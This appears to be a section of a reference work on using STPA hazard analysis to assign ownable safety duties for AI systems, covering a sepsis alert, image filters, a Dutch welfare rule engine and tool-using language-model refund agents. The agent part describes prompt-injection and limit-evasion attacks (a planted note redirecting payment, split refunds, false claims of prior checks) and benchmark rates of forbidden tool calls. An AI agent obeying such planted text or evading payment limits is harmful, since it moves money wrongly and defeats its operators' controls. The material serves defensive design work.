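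Another chain concerns the training data. A responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to the data scientists. The data scientists send no feedback to the analyst, who therefore doesn't learn whether anyone applied the requirements or whether they worked. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a procedure for approving data quality.

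STPA is good at finding gaps like this, because the missing arrow is easy to see once somebody has drawn the others. It is also easy to turn into a duty. The data scientist reports what the filters removed and what they missed, and training doesn't start until the analyst has approved the report. The 2023 study has a similar case, in which the product team adjusts the image model without seeing the results of the filter that screens its images.

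The analyst still couldn't carry out this duty without enough time. In one loss scenario, the analyst can't review the data and write the requirements before the launch. In others, several products are waiting for review at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. NASA's warrant holders faced a similar risk when they had to decide on every waiver, but they had the authority to refuse. In the image case, Rismani and colleagues trace some loss scenarios to teams that assume the product's schedule always comes first. An analyst who is responsible for reviewing the data but can't delay a launch lacks the authority to insist on the review.

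Rismani and colleagues connect such problems to company culture, including the profit-driven culture of the technology industry. They are probably right, but a culture can't be assigned a duty. Specific people set the launch date and decide how many analysts to employ, and the diagram would be more useful if it included them. They could then be given a duty, such as postponing a launch if the review isn't finished.

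The third image diagram covers a filmmaker who makes a storyboard for a client. Rismani and colleagues first considered the use of image tools in general, but this was too vague for anyone to say who could prevent what. They then limited the diagram to a single video. The filmmaker controls the prompts and the choice of images, the client sets the requirements, and somebody decides whether to publish. These duties are easy to assign, but the narrow boundary leaves out people who use the same tool for something else.

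### Retraining and wider use

PHASE adds one kind of loss scenario, in which a system changes faster than its safeguards through retraining, an update or a new use. Rismani and colleagues write that traditional STPA, which engineers apply to systems with fixed capabilities, doesn't typically cover such scenarios.

That is a little unfair to the tradition, which has dealt with change before. At Moerdijk, the catalyst had changed since the original tests and nobody had repeated them, and the MIT team's simulation for NASA modeled how safeguards weaken over time. But AI systems can change more often, and an analyst may be able to see less of the change.

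The guideline advises analysts to update their work, especially when the control structure changes. But retraining can change a model's behavior even when the control structure stays the same. A month after a doctor prescribes an insulin agent that keeps learning, the agent might follow a different dosing policy. Once doctors act on the sepsis model's alarms, they will treat some babies earlier, so the hospital's new records will partly reflect the model's influence. Retraining the model on those records without accounting for that influence could make it worse.

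Wider use is easier to notice but just as easy to neglect. The hospital might start using the alert for babies born less prematurely than those in the original data, or a product team might copy an image filter into an app for children. The shuttle programme's rule for reopening a hazard analysis was too narrow to cover the foam. An AI developer needs a broader rule that covers each retraining and each new group of users, and a named person who can stop the release until somebody has reviewed the analysis again. PHASE recommends updating the analysis but doesn't specify who should do it.

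### How far the chains reach

The argument for traceable accountability is that every loss in an STPA leads back to a controller. To draw the diagram, the analysts have to decide who controls whom, as they did with the mandatory alert. Rismani and colleagues infer that an organisation can then hold particular roles or groups responsible for particular parts of the system.

The links are real, and the sepsis case shows their value, but they only identify who has the task. Accountability also requires somebody to write the task down as a requirement, assign it to someone, and check on it. The supplement to *From Silos to Systems* describes safety requirements as the next step after the loss scenarios, but calls developing them "beyond the scope of this guideline". It contains no worked-out requirements for any of the nine diagrams.

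The 2023 study has the same gap. Rismani and colleagues report that their STPA produced a list of unsafe control actions and corresponding safety requirements, but they print only the unsafe control actions, and even that list is incomplete. They count 22 unsafe control actions for data processing and 16 for integrating the models, yet the appendix prints the same eight under both headings. An outsider therefore cannot follow most of the chains.

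Measured against the ownable duty, the chains do unequally well.

| Duty that the chain suggests | Holder | Authority and feedback | Way to check | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep signs of doctors' suspicion out of the sepsis data | The team that prepares the data | Chooses the features, but needs doctors to explain the records | A doctor could review the list of features | Not reported |
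| Never give a patient too much insulin | The agent, which is a program | Sets the dose; has glucose readings but nothing else from the patient | Records of glucose and doses | A program can't accept a duty, and no person is named |
| Keep the image filter's threshold right for each product | Developers, the product team or the responsible machine-learning team | Unclear; may lack the time and the technical knowledge | None until the company sets acceptable error rates | Not reported |

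The first duty needs only a decision by the hospital. It is also the closest to a real project, with identifiable people who do the work. The other two would each need a holder before anyone could ask whether that holder had accepted the duty.

Writing the requirements would not have taken long, because Thomas's templates turn an unsafe control action into a requirement almost mechanically. For example, "the responsible machine-learning team shall review the filter thresholds before each launch" follows directly from the analysis. Only the organisation can supply the harder parts, which are the error rate, the deadline and the name of whoever is responsible. The developers of Google's road-closure program could supply these themselves. The two experts on the sepsis model supplied information, but Rismani and colleagues do not report that the hospital or any image company changed anything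 as a result. They call the 2023 analysis a proof of concept, and that description fits the later cases too.

They also acknowledge that STPA represents shared decisions and informal influence poorly, because it treats every relationship as control and feedback, and that the diagrams depend on what the analyst chose to include. They warn that a company could use a bad analysis to justify an unsafe design.

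Of the three systems, the sepsis alert is the one whose remaining safety responsibilities are easiest to assign. While it runs in shadow mode, a missed alarm harms nobody, and the hospital can compare the model's output with what the doctors later found. Before physicians start seeing alarms, the hospital could decide who sets the threshold, who reviews the missed cases, and when a physician may overrule the alert.

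## A welfare eligibility tool in a Dutch city

Avola is a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Unlike the sepsis alert, it is already in use, so a mistake can leave someone without money to live on. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to Avola as part of a study of public registers of algorithms. City staff, campaigners and the ombudsman's office, which mediates disputes between residents and the city, helped with the analysis.

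Avola is a business rule engine, a program that applies rules people have written, and it does not learn from data. Its rules come from the laws on benefits, and legal experts check them. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, developed it. Avola makes a recommendation about each applicant, and the caseworker makes the final decision. It is much simpler than the program in Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues' *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2025), an opaque machine-learning model that officials in a major Dutch city used to help detect welfare fraud.

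If Avola gets a case wrong, the mistake is in a rule or in the applicant's data, and somebody with access to both can look for it. That should make duties easy to assign, and the city can't cite the opacity of machine learning as an excuse if nobody is responsible for correcting Avola's errors.

### A public list of algorithms

The childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, gave the Dutch good reason to want to know how their government uses algorithms. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, uses STPA to explain how the scandal could happen. The authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and people stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Its risk models flagged anything new about people on the list for a manual check, which made a finding of fraud more likely. Until 2019, the authority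 also used the list to train and test those models.

Public bodies now describe their algorithms in the national Algorithm Register. The register had 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Digital Government, a Dutch government website, reports that the interior ministry calls registration "just the starting point" for a discussion of safeguards, risks and responsibilities.

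Scholars disagree about how useful such registers are. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, describes critics who think governments disclose only politically harmless algorithms and give too little detail to hold anyone to account. Others think a register makes an organisation take stock of the algorithms it uses and what could go wrong, even if few citizens read it.

The city that uses Avola also has its own register, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola labels it high-risk. It describes the data and laws behind the recommendations, the caseworker's role, and the complaints procedure. It also records that the city has carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments, but only with a "Yes" for each and no findings.

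### Six maps merged into one

The study had five stages. De Troya and colleagues interviewed four municipal employees, then drafted a map of Avola's control structure. Next they held a workshop on the register with two researchers from the ombudsman's office and two campaigners, one from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and one from the Open State Foundation. These four and two of the municipal employees then corrected the draft map, in separate three-hour workshops for outsiders and employees. Finally, De Troya and colleagues merged the six corrected maps into one and used it for a full STPA.

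Engineers usually do STPA with people who design, run or manage the system. The study's main addition to the method is including outsiders, but the participants took part only in the second step, drawing the control structure. The researchers identified the unsafe control actions and wrote the loss scenarios themselves.

Some important people were also missing. Because the researchers were mainly interested in the register, they didn't interview Avola's developers. None of the eight participants was a caseworker or benefits applicant. The product owner, the municipal employee who commissions and manages work on Avola, gave an interview but did not attend a mapping workshop.

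The municipal staff added the politicians above them. The campaigners added ways to complain outside the municipality, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the two assessments and whether those assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that residents could turn to for help.

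De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards they found. That seems right, but the workshops weren't the only reason they found them. The most damaging evidence came from the fundamental rights assessment, which the municipality let the researchers read. An analyst with that document might have found much of the same problem without holding any workshops.

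### How a wrong refusal could survive every check

The analysis contains four hypothetical loss scenarios. The researchers did not observe any of these errors in Avola. Together, the scenarios describe how a resident could wrongly lose a benefit and then fail to get the decision changed.

In the first scenario, Avola uses an out-of-date record from a government database and recommends refusing an eligible applicant. One of the ombudsman's staff raised the possibility of Avola using such records. The unsafe control action is that the caseworker approves the recommendation. The caseworker may trust Avola because it seems simply to apply the law. Disagreeing may also take more effort, since the caseworker may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check, and may be short of time.

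The register presents the caseworker's final say as a safeguard, but how well it protects people depends on what the caseworker knows. In the childcare scandal, the tax authority by default ticked a box marked "1x1" on certain cases to show they needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the debt collection centre had been told something different and took the tick as proof of fraud, so they denied people personal payment plans. Enbergs and colleagues treat this as a wrong mental model, and telling those caseworkers to be more careful would not have corrected it.

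In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) had found similar concerns among twelve Dutch public professionals, whom they interviewed at ten organisations that use or supervise machine learning. Several interviewees doubted that officials without training could meaningfully check a system's output. Two described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions until all the organisations involved met and discovered that the one receiving the data had interpreted it differently from the one supplying it. A caseworker looking at a single file would have had little chance of noticing that.

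In the second scenario, the applicant complains. The municipality sends the complaint to the relevant department and then to the responsible caseworker, who may well have made the decision. The applicant may not know enough about Avola to explain what went wrong. The unsafe control action is that the citizen is "unable to contest Avola via complaints procedure".

A successful complaint could still leave the underlying error in place. If a badly written rule affects forty applicants and three of them complain to different caseworkers, each caseworker might fix one case and treat it as a one-off. De Troya and colleagues found that the city did not track error rates, and they suspect that nobody combines complaints to look for patterns. This leads to two more unsafe control actions, because nobody triggers a request to change Avola and so the designer doesn't correct it. Avola does send incident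 reports to Bizzomate, but one of the campaigners couldn't tell whether these covered wrong decisions or only technical faults.

In the third scenario, the case reaches the ombudsman, who asks how the municipality turned the law into rules. Municipal staff hand over the fundamental rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" before deployment but doesn't explain what they involved. The unsafe control action is that the ombudsman cannot respond to the citizen's complaint.

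In the last scenario, campaigners or the ombudsman consider going to court and need evidence. The unsafe control action is that civil society organisations cannot contest Avola on technical grounds. The assessment included a question about which measures the city used to evaluate Avola's errors. The answer was that errors happen, but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city can't know that the errors are marginal if nobody has counted them. A freedom of information request wouldn't help, because the city has no figures to release.

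The researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola violated fundamental rights. They add that Bizzomate may test it rigorously even though the results didn't reach the form, and they attribute the thin answers to a lack of staff and expertise. But the assessment recorded that the city had no proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm. The researchers planned to ask why the city had deployed it anyway, but don't report an answer. According to Digital Government's *Algorithms*, the national government revised the assessment form in February 2026 to better fit officials' practical experience and the EU's AI Act. The revised form may prompt better questions, but someone still has to collect the figures needed to answer them.

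### Responsible for something they can't do

De Troya and colleagues print six unsafe control actions from a longer analysis. Three belong to the citizen, the ombudsman and the campaigners, and all three arise because these actors lack information. The analysis therefore traces losses to particular actors, as in the "accountability chains" that Rismani and colleagues describe, but half of these chains lead to people who would act if they could.

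Thomas's templates turn an unsafe control action into a requirement. Applied to the citizen, they would give something like "the citizen shall contest a wrong decision through the complaints procedure". Nobody would accept this as a safety requirement for a welfare system, because it would make the person who lost the benefit responsible for finding the error.

The wording "unable to contest" is part of the problem because it combines an action the citizen doesn't take with the reason for not taking it, and STPA leaves reasons to the fourth step. The deeper problem is treating the citizen as a controller. In the *STPA Handbook*, being able to trigger a response does not amount to control. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the pilots' message is still feedback. Similarly, a complaint may oblige the municipality to reply, but it doesn't let the citizen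 direct the municipality.

The handbook tells beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. For example, analysts who label a control action as feedback will look for missing feedback in the next step and find the same scenarios. This holds for finding hazards but not for assigning duties, because a missing control action is the fault of whoever should have given it, while missing feedback raises the question of who should have provided a channel for it.

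The Dutch government encourages the same confusion. The national register's website presents openness as a way for the public to "better control" the government, and the professionals interviewed in 2024 also described citizens as controllers. Delfos and colleagues argue that a controller needs a clear goal, the ability to influence the system, a model of how it works, and a way to observe its state, and that expecting citizens to have all of these is currently unrealistic. One interviewee, a data scientist, said that whoever is responsible "should have the chance to prevent" accidents.

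Official bodies can be in the same position. Delfos and colleagues note that parliament made the Dutch Data Protection Authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal mandate beyond data protection. Avola's ombudsman is better placed because the city council grants the office its mandate and the municipality has to cooperate with its investigations. The ombudsman can demand the results of the legal tests, if somebody recorded them. The campaigners have no such power and can only try to influence those who do.

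Each of the six can be rewritten as a duty for the municipality or the supplier. The duties below are this reference's own interpretation, and de Troya and colleagues do not propose them.

| Unsafe control action in the analysis | Possible duty | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker approves an erroneous recommendation | Show the caseworker which rule and data led to each recommendation, and how old the data are; allow time to check | Municipality |
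| Nobody triggers a change request | Review complaints and corrected decisions together every three months, and report repeated errors to the supplier | Municipality's product owner |
| Designer fails to correct the model | Fix a reported error by an agreed deadline, repeat the legal tests, and help the city find past decisions that the error affected | Supplier |
| Citizen is unable to contest Avola | State in each refusal that Avola was used and what data it relied on; give complaints to someone who did not make the decision | Municipality |
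| Ombudsman is unable to respond to a complaint | Keep the rules and test results, and hand them over within a set time | Municipality, with records from the supplier |
| Campaigners are unable to contest Avola on technical grounds | Measure how often Avola is wrong and publish the figures | Municipality |

The caseworker still has a duty to check recommendations, and now has the means to do it. The citizen, the ombudsman and the campaigners can still complain, investigate and sue, but the system no longer depends on them to find errors the city hasn't looked for.

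The product owner's duty is probably the closest to one that someone could own. It belongs to one identifiable person, who already manages changes to Avola, and an auditor could check it by comparing the complaints with the change requests. But the product owner lacks the necessary feedback, because complaints currently go to individual caseworkers. The product owner would also have to accept the job, and the municipality would have to make time for it.

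Measuring errors is harder but possible. The city could pick a few hundred past cases at random, have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing Avola's recommendation, and investigate every disagreement. If caseworkers do write a justification whenever they overrule Avola, the city also has a record of Avola's suspected mistakes. Quality assurance staff apparently read these justifications to check on the caseworkers, and could use them to check on Avola too.

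The supplier's duty depends on its contract. Interviewees told Delfos and colleagues that sharing responsibility with a private company makes it harder to know who is accountable when something goes wrong, and that such companies may misunderstand how a public body will use the system. One of the campaigners asked which body holds Bizzomate to account, a question the register didn't answer. The municipality can't order Bizzomate's staff around as NASA's administrator could order his own offices. It can put deadlines and test reports into the contract, and refuse to renew if the company won't agree. (What the law requires of AI developers is a separate matter.)

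### The only human connection on the map

The ombudsman's staff had a more basic objection to the exercise. One said their work was about "the human interest" and the map represented "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. They cared more about how a decision affected someone than about how the system worked, and one thought the register gave only an "illusion of explanatory power".

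De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps can't convey the human story and are unlikely to mean much to the people affected. An ombudsman deals with one person who has not been paid, but a control structure shows that person only as a box labelled "citizen". It leaves out that they have two children and are behind on the rent.

Some of what they missed belongs in STPA's first step, when analysts list the losses. The three losses in the printed excerpt are denial of benefits, deteriorating performance, and being unable to contest a decision. Someone who had lived on benefits might have added going weeks without income while the city corrects its mistake, or repeatedly having to prove the same facts. Either would have led the analysts to different duties, such as continuing a payment until the city has settled a dispute. But nobody took part in the study as a benefits applicant, and the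 workshops asked participants about the map instead of the losses.

De Troya and colleagues argue that choosing what to put on a map is political, because people with different roles and amounts of power disagree about what matters. The city's register reflects the concerns of the politicians who commissioned it. The researchers also shaped their own map, since they wrote the first draft, picked the groups to invite and merged the results.

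An earlier paper, *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer example of what such choices can do. It defines a misabstraction as a representation that leaves out critical context and causes problems when people use it. The paper examines the documents in which the Dutch public employment agency invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers with work. The documents covered privacy and security in detail. They promised better search results but set no minimum standard of accuracy. They included no way for jobseekers to complain about the system and did not mention the law against discrimination.

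According to the 2025 paper, the agency may well have had a complaints department already. The omissions had also harmed no one, because nobody had built the system yet. But a supplier could have met every requirement in the documents with a system whose recommendations were useless, or were worse for some groups than for others. The people who wrote the specification had decided, perhaps without noticing, what the supplier would not have to do, and an analyst can do the same by leaving something off a control structure.

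Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology co-wrote *From Silos to Systems* and all the Dutch studies that apply system safety here. The studies use different evidence, but because they share an author, their agreement that such systems need this kind of analysis is not fully independent. None of them tests whether a city makes fewer wrong decisions when it involves outsiders in an STPA.

The Avola map does show why it matters who takes part in the analysis. Municipal staff explained that the city's aldermen commission Avola and use the results of the risk assessments to approve or reject it before deployment, which the register had not made clear. Unlike citizens and caseworkers, the aldermen could refuse to approve the next version until the city has counted the errors in this one. Yet all six of the printed unsafe control actions concern people below the aldermen or outside the municipality's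 chain of command.

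## Language-model agents that use tools

Avola only recommends a decision for a caseworker to make, while a language-model agent can also carry the decision out. It consists of a language model and a set of tools, which are ordinary programs that look up orders, send emails or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format (a tool call). The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Unlike the insulin agent, a language-model agent doesn't have to learn from rewards.

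The model belongs above the payment system in a control structure because it issues commands that move money. Someone must be responsible for those commands, and a hypothetical example helps identify who.

### A shop that lets a model pay refunds

An online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund claims by chat. The shop and all its numbers are fictional. The loss is that money ends up in the wrong place, either because the shop pays somebody it owes nothing or because a customer never gets money the shop owes. Two hazards can lead to it:

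- H1: The payment system holds an order to pay someone the shop doesn't owe.
- H2: A customer whom the shop owes a refund has no payment on the way by the promised date.

The system has four controllers. The policy owner, a manager in the finance department, writes the refund rules. The platform team connects the model to its tools and can disconnect it. The model talks to customers and calls the refund tool. A human reviewer decides the claims that the model forwards. The policy owner wants customers to prove their identity before any refund above $200, and this rule is in the model's standing instructions, called its prompt.

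Crossing five control actions with STPA's four unsafe types gives twenty cells.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy owner sets the limit for refunds without an identity check | A new kind of product has no limit (H1) | The limit is $5,000, more than almost any order (H1) | The owner lowers the limit weeks after a fraud begins (H1) | A higher limit for the holidays stays in force until March (H1) |
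| Platform team suspends the refund tool | The tool stays on while the model pays false claims (H1) | Nobody is available to pay refunds by hand (H2) | The team acts after a weekend of false payments (H1) | The team restores the tool before fixing the fault (H1) |
| Model pays a refund | A valid claim goes unpaid (H2) | The model pays $900 without an identity check (H1) | The model pays before the returned goods arrive (H1) | Doesn't apply |
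| Model refuses a refund | A false claim stays open, but no money moves (no hazard) | The model refuses a valid claim (H2) | The model refuses before the customer has sent the evidence (H2) | Doesn't apply |
| Reviewer approves a refund | A valid claim sits in the queue (H2) | The reviewer approves an impostor's claim (H1) | The reviewer approves before the proof of identity arrives (H1) | Doesn't apply |

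Sixteen cells yield a hazard. Three don't apply, because paying, refusing and approving are single acts with no duration, and one is harmless. Five of the sixteen hazards involve the model and the other eleven come from the shop's own staff, so a shop that tested only the model's behaviour would miss those eleven. The proportion would differ for other control actions.

### From one cell to three duties

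For the $900 refund, the unsafe control action is that the model refunds more than $200 when the customer has not passed an identity check.

This could happen in several ways. A fraudster might write that a colleague has already checked, and the model might accept the claim. The identity service might time out and return an empty result, which the model treats as a pass. Or the model might pay the $900 as five refunds of $180, each of them under the limit.

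Because of the last scenario, the safety constraint has to be that the shop must not refund more than $200 in total on one order unless the identity service has confirmed the account holder's identity within the past hour. The analyst divides this constraint among three holders.

| Holder | Duty | What the holder needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy owner | Set the limit, define what counts as proof of identity, and review both every month | Figures on fraud, refusals and complaints; authority to change the rules |
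| Platform team | Make the refund tool reject any call that breaks the constraint, and test this before each release | Identity records that the model can't alter; authority to hold back a release |
| Reviewer | Decide within one working day the claims of customers who can't pass the automatic check | The order history, a way to phone the customer, authority to refuse, and enough time |

Any one of these duties can be neglected even when the others are met. If the policy owner sets the limit too high, at $5,000, the shop will lose money even if the platform team's check works perfectly. The platform team's duty is the easiest to audit, because anyone with a test account can send the tool a $900 call with no identity record and see whether it goes through.

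### A reviewer with three minutes

Suppose the only reviewer receives 120 claims a day. A seven-and-a-half-hour day, less an hour and a half for breaks, meetings and paperwork, leaves 360 minutes, or three minutes per claim. Reading the order history, comparing addresses and phoning the customer takes eight minutes per claim.

Reviewing 120 claims at eight minutes each would take 16 hours. The reviewer can do 45 properly and leaves 75 for the next day, when another 120 arrive. By the end of a five-day week, the backlog is 375. The reviewer could meet the deadline only by approving claims at a glance, which leads to H1, while working carefully leads to H2.

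This duty, like the Uber driver's duty to watch the road, can meet all the criteria for an ownable duty and still be more than one person can do.

People other than the reviewer are responsible for the remedies. The shop could employ three reviewers. The platform team could have the identity service contact customers automatically, leaving perhaps 30 claims a day for a person to handle, or four hours of work. The policy owner could raise the limit and accept more fraud. In any case, someone other than the reviewer should monitor the queue and have the authority to act when it grows, since 30 claims a day could easily become 90 after a holiday sale.

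### Why the model can't hold the duty

STPA allows an analyst to assign the model the responsibility "check identity before a large refund", just as it allows an analyst to assign one to a set of wheel brakes. But the model can't be accountable for that duty. It can produce the sentence "I accept responsibility for checking identity", but the sentence won't affect the next conversation unless someone stores it and feeds it back in. Nobody can discipline the model or make it answer for poor performance. The platform team may also replace it with another company's model, which would leave the duty unassigned.

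Responsibility therefore has to pass from the model to whoever can constrain it. To find them, the analyst can list what limits the model's actions and ask who controls each limit. The platform team controls the tools, the prompt and the choice of model. The policy owner controls the rules that the tools apply. The company that trained the model controls its weights, but the shop can't give that company orders and has to rely on a contract.

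The reviewer is probably most likely to end up with this responsibility by default, but is the wrong choice because they see only the claims that reach the queue and can't stop the model from paying the others.

A health-care case shows what happens when analysts leave this step out. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) examines a program that chose patients for extra care. It automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Its developers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their costs are low even when they are very ill. Black patients in the program were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

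In the analysis, the algorithm and the doctors have the same safety responsibility, which is to assign patients with complex needs to the programme. The doctors were in a poor position to meet it because the algorithm enrolled patients automatically and, according to Walsh and Schulker, the doctors trusted it and had similar biases. The engineers could have trained the algorithm to predict something other than cost, and the administrators could have withheld approval. These two groups are the natural choice to take over the algorithm's responsibility, although neither had any feedback on how it performed in use. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting a better measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing the results of the algorithm's decisions. Both recommendations are sensible, but Walsh and Schulker don't specify who should carry them out.

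### Asking the model or checking the call

The shop can put its identity rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or it can build the rule into the refund tool. In the second case, a few lines of ordinary code add up the refunds on the order, look up the identity record, and reject the model's call for the $900 if the constraint isn't met.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the first method a "Pretty Please" request. It is the only method available for some rules, such as a rule against flattering customers, because no simple code can detect flattery. But it is a mistake to use it for a rule that code could enforce.

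*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well stating a policy in a model's prompt prevents violations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received requests designed to make it break a policy, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. Without the policy in its prompt, the model made a forbidden tool call in over 98% of these cases. With the policy, it did so in 13% to 15% of them, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

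So the prompt prevented most of the violations. The 13% to 15% rate was measured under deliberate pressure, and ordinary customers would presumably trigger fewer violations. But fraudsters apply deliberate pressure, and they can try more than once. In every violating test case, the agent used a permitted tool but got the amount, the record or the circumstances wrong, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none of the violations.

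Shang and colleagues also trained a second model to judge each call, which reduced the rate to about 8%. They did this for policies that exist only in ordinary language, and they note that developers can use complete executable checks directly where those are available.

Violations can also go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied simulated airline customer service, where the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if this violates the airline's policy. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message, so an operator would have seen a polite conversation and a completed task.

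Four small checks read the database before each change and blocked forbidden changes. With these checks added, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from only one run. Such checks added little in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules, which is a good reason to build the rule into the refund tool itself.

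One of the checks accounted for almost all the correct blocks, stopping 161 calls without a mistake. Another was right only 5% of the time. In the refund shop, most of the customers turned away by a check like that would be honest, and the model would presumably tell them that policy didn't allow their refund. Deterministic code can repeat the same mistake every time, so someone has to review a sample of blocked calls.

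*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough system of this kind. Its 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom service are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A program between the agent and its tools tests each call against these rules. For example, it checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed this exact change.

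In one example, an agent handling an exchange reads a planted note with instructions to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The agent follows the instructions without the program, but with it the call fails because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed. The model can't bypass the confirmation by claiming that the customer agreed, because the confirmation must come from a separate screen and can be used only once.

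Across five small models, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the program, in 28 of 1,390 simulated conversations, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the program and 68.9% when it only refused calls. When it also reported which rule the model had broken, they completed 70.9%, and that smaller drop may be due to chance.

The program interfered with legitimate work much more in another test, which was built around attacks. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents no permission to change anything, so legitimate requests for changes failed along with the attacks, which in the shop example amounts to reducing H1 by causing H2.

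They also proved that the program applies the rules exactly as written, but not that the rules are the right ones. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's policies and people corrected them, and the proof can't reveal a rule that everyone overlooked. The program checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving harmful advice in its reply. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP model is, the more likely people are to treat passing the analysis as proof that the system is safe. A machine-checked proof probably makes that mistake more tempting.

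### Deriving the rules with STPA

These experiments are good evidence that code can enforce a rule, but the researchers started from written policies or ready-made templates. A shop that has never thought about split refunds won't have a rule against them. STPA could help the shop find such missing rules, and researchers have tried this in two related papers.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose a modified STPA for products that contain a machine-learning model. They treat the model as an unreliable component. After listing the hazards, they design controllers around the model to keep its mistakes from causing harm. In their example, a program that recommends trails, they used language models to help draft lists of 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then narrowed the list of hazards to 50.

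The method is appealing because nobody can design controls for 1,159 hazards. Its main difficulty is that whoever reduces them to 50 has decided that the other 1,109 can wait. Assigning responsibility for that decision is at least as important as assigning responsibility for any of the controls.

One of the resulting controls assigns a specific duty to a person. Hong and colleagues concluded that the project should name someone to check in every month with the person who operates the system's dashboard. The job is modest, but an auditor could check on it by asking to see the notes from the last meeting. Theirs is a position paper, and they didn't test the design in a working product.

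*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi and colleagues, 2026), which Hong and Kästner also co-wrote, applies similar ideas to agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send email. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. Every tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

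To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues list the people an agent affects and what each of them values, turn each value into a possible loss, and ask what the agent could do to cause it. They then write a requirement and translate it into a rule that a program can test.

| Loss | Requirement | Enforceable rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information leaks | Notification emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | Event details are private to anyone not attending, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
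| Attendees learn of a change too late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |

The translation matters because a program can test whether a piece of data carries a label marking it as private to the recipient, but not whether a detail is "essential". The program sits outside the agent and can block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Doshi and colleagues want to reserve confirmation for decisions that could cause a real loss, because people who get too many requests stop reading them, as the shop's reviewer would.

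The two rules can conflict, like the constraints on the train doors. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so this would also block the notifications that the second rule requires. Somebody has to decide whether privacy or prompt notice comes first, because the rules don't rank them.

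The approach also depends on how tools are labeled. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which tool descriptions are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to be labeled with what it can do, how confidential its data are, and whether its output can be trusted. A company can probably rely on such labels for tools it built itself, but it would need a trusted supplier or some kind of certificate for tools built by others.

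A formal model describes the calendar agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for describing systems logically. A program searched all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent and sufficient for the system as described. The engine that would intercept a real agent's calls is future work, so no language model has yet run under these rules.

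Their version of STPA also leaves out the control structure, and therefore the step that assigns responsibilities to controllers. They mention developers who choose the policies, tool providers who supply the labels and users who confirm, but don't give any of them a specific duty. The omission is understandable in a short paper about software, but it means the analysis doesn't identify who maintains the rules.

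### What a program can enforce and what people still have to do

When a program enforces a requirement, it blocks any call that breaks the rule, as the identity check in the refund tool does. A duty, by contrast, needs a person who has to act and can be asked why they didn't. The platform team has a duty to keep the identity check in place. Each enforced requirement leaves some work like this for people, and the research on agents has little on who should do it.

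| Work | What the program enforces | What someone still has to do | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doshi and colleagues | Emails leave out data private to the recipient (in a formal model) | Label the data correctly and decide what needs confirmation | Tool providers and developers in general |
| Sankar and colleagues | Tool calls that break the written rules don't run | Review the rules and make sure no call bypasses the check | Human reviewers, with no role specified |
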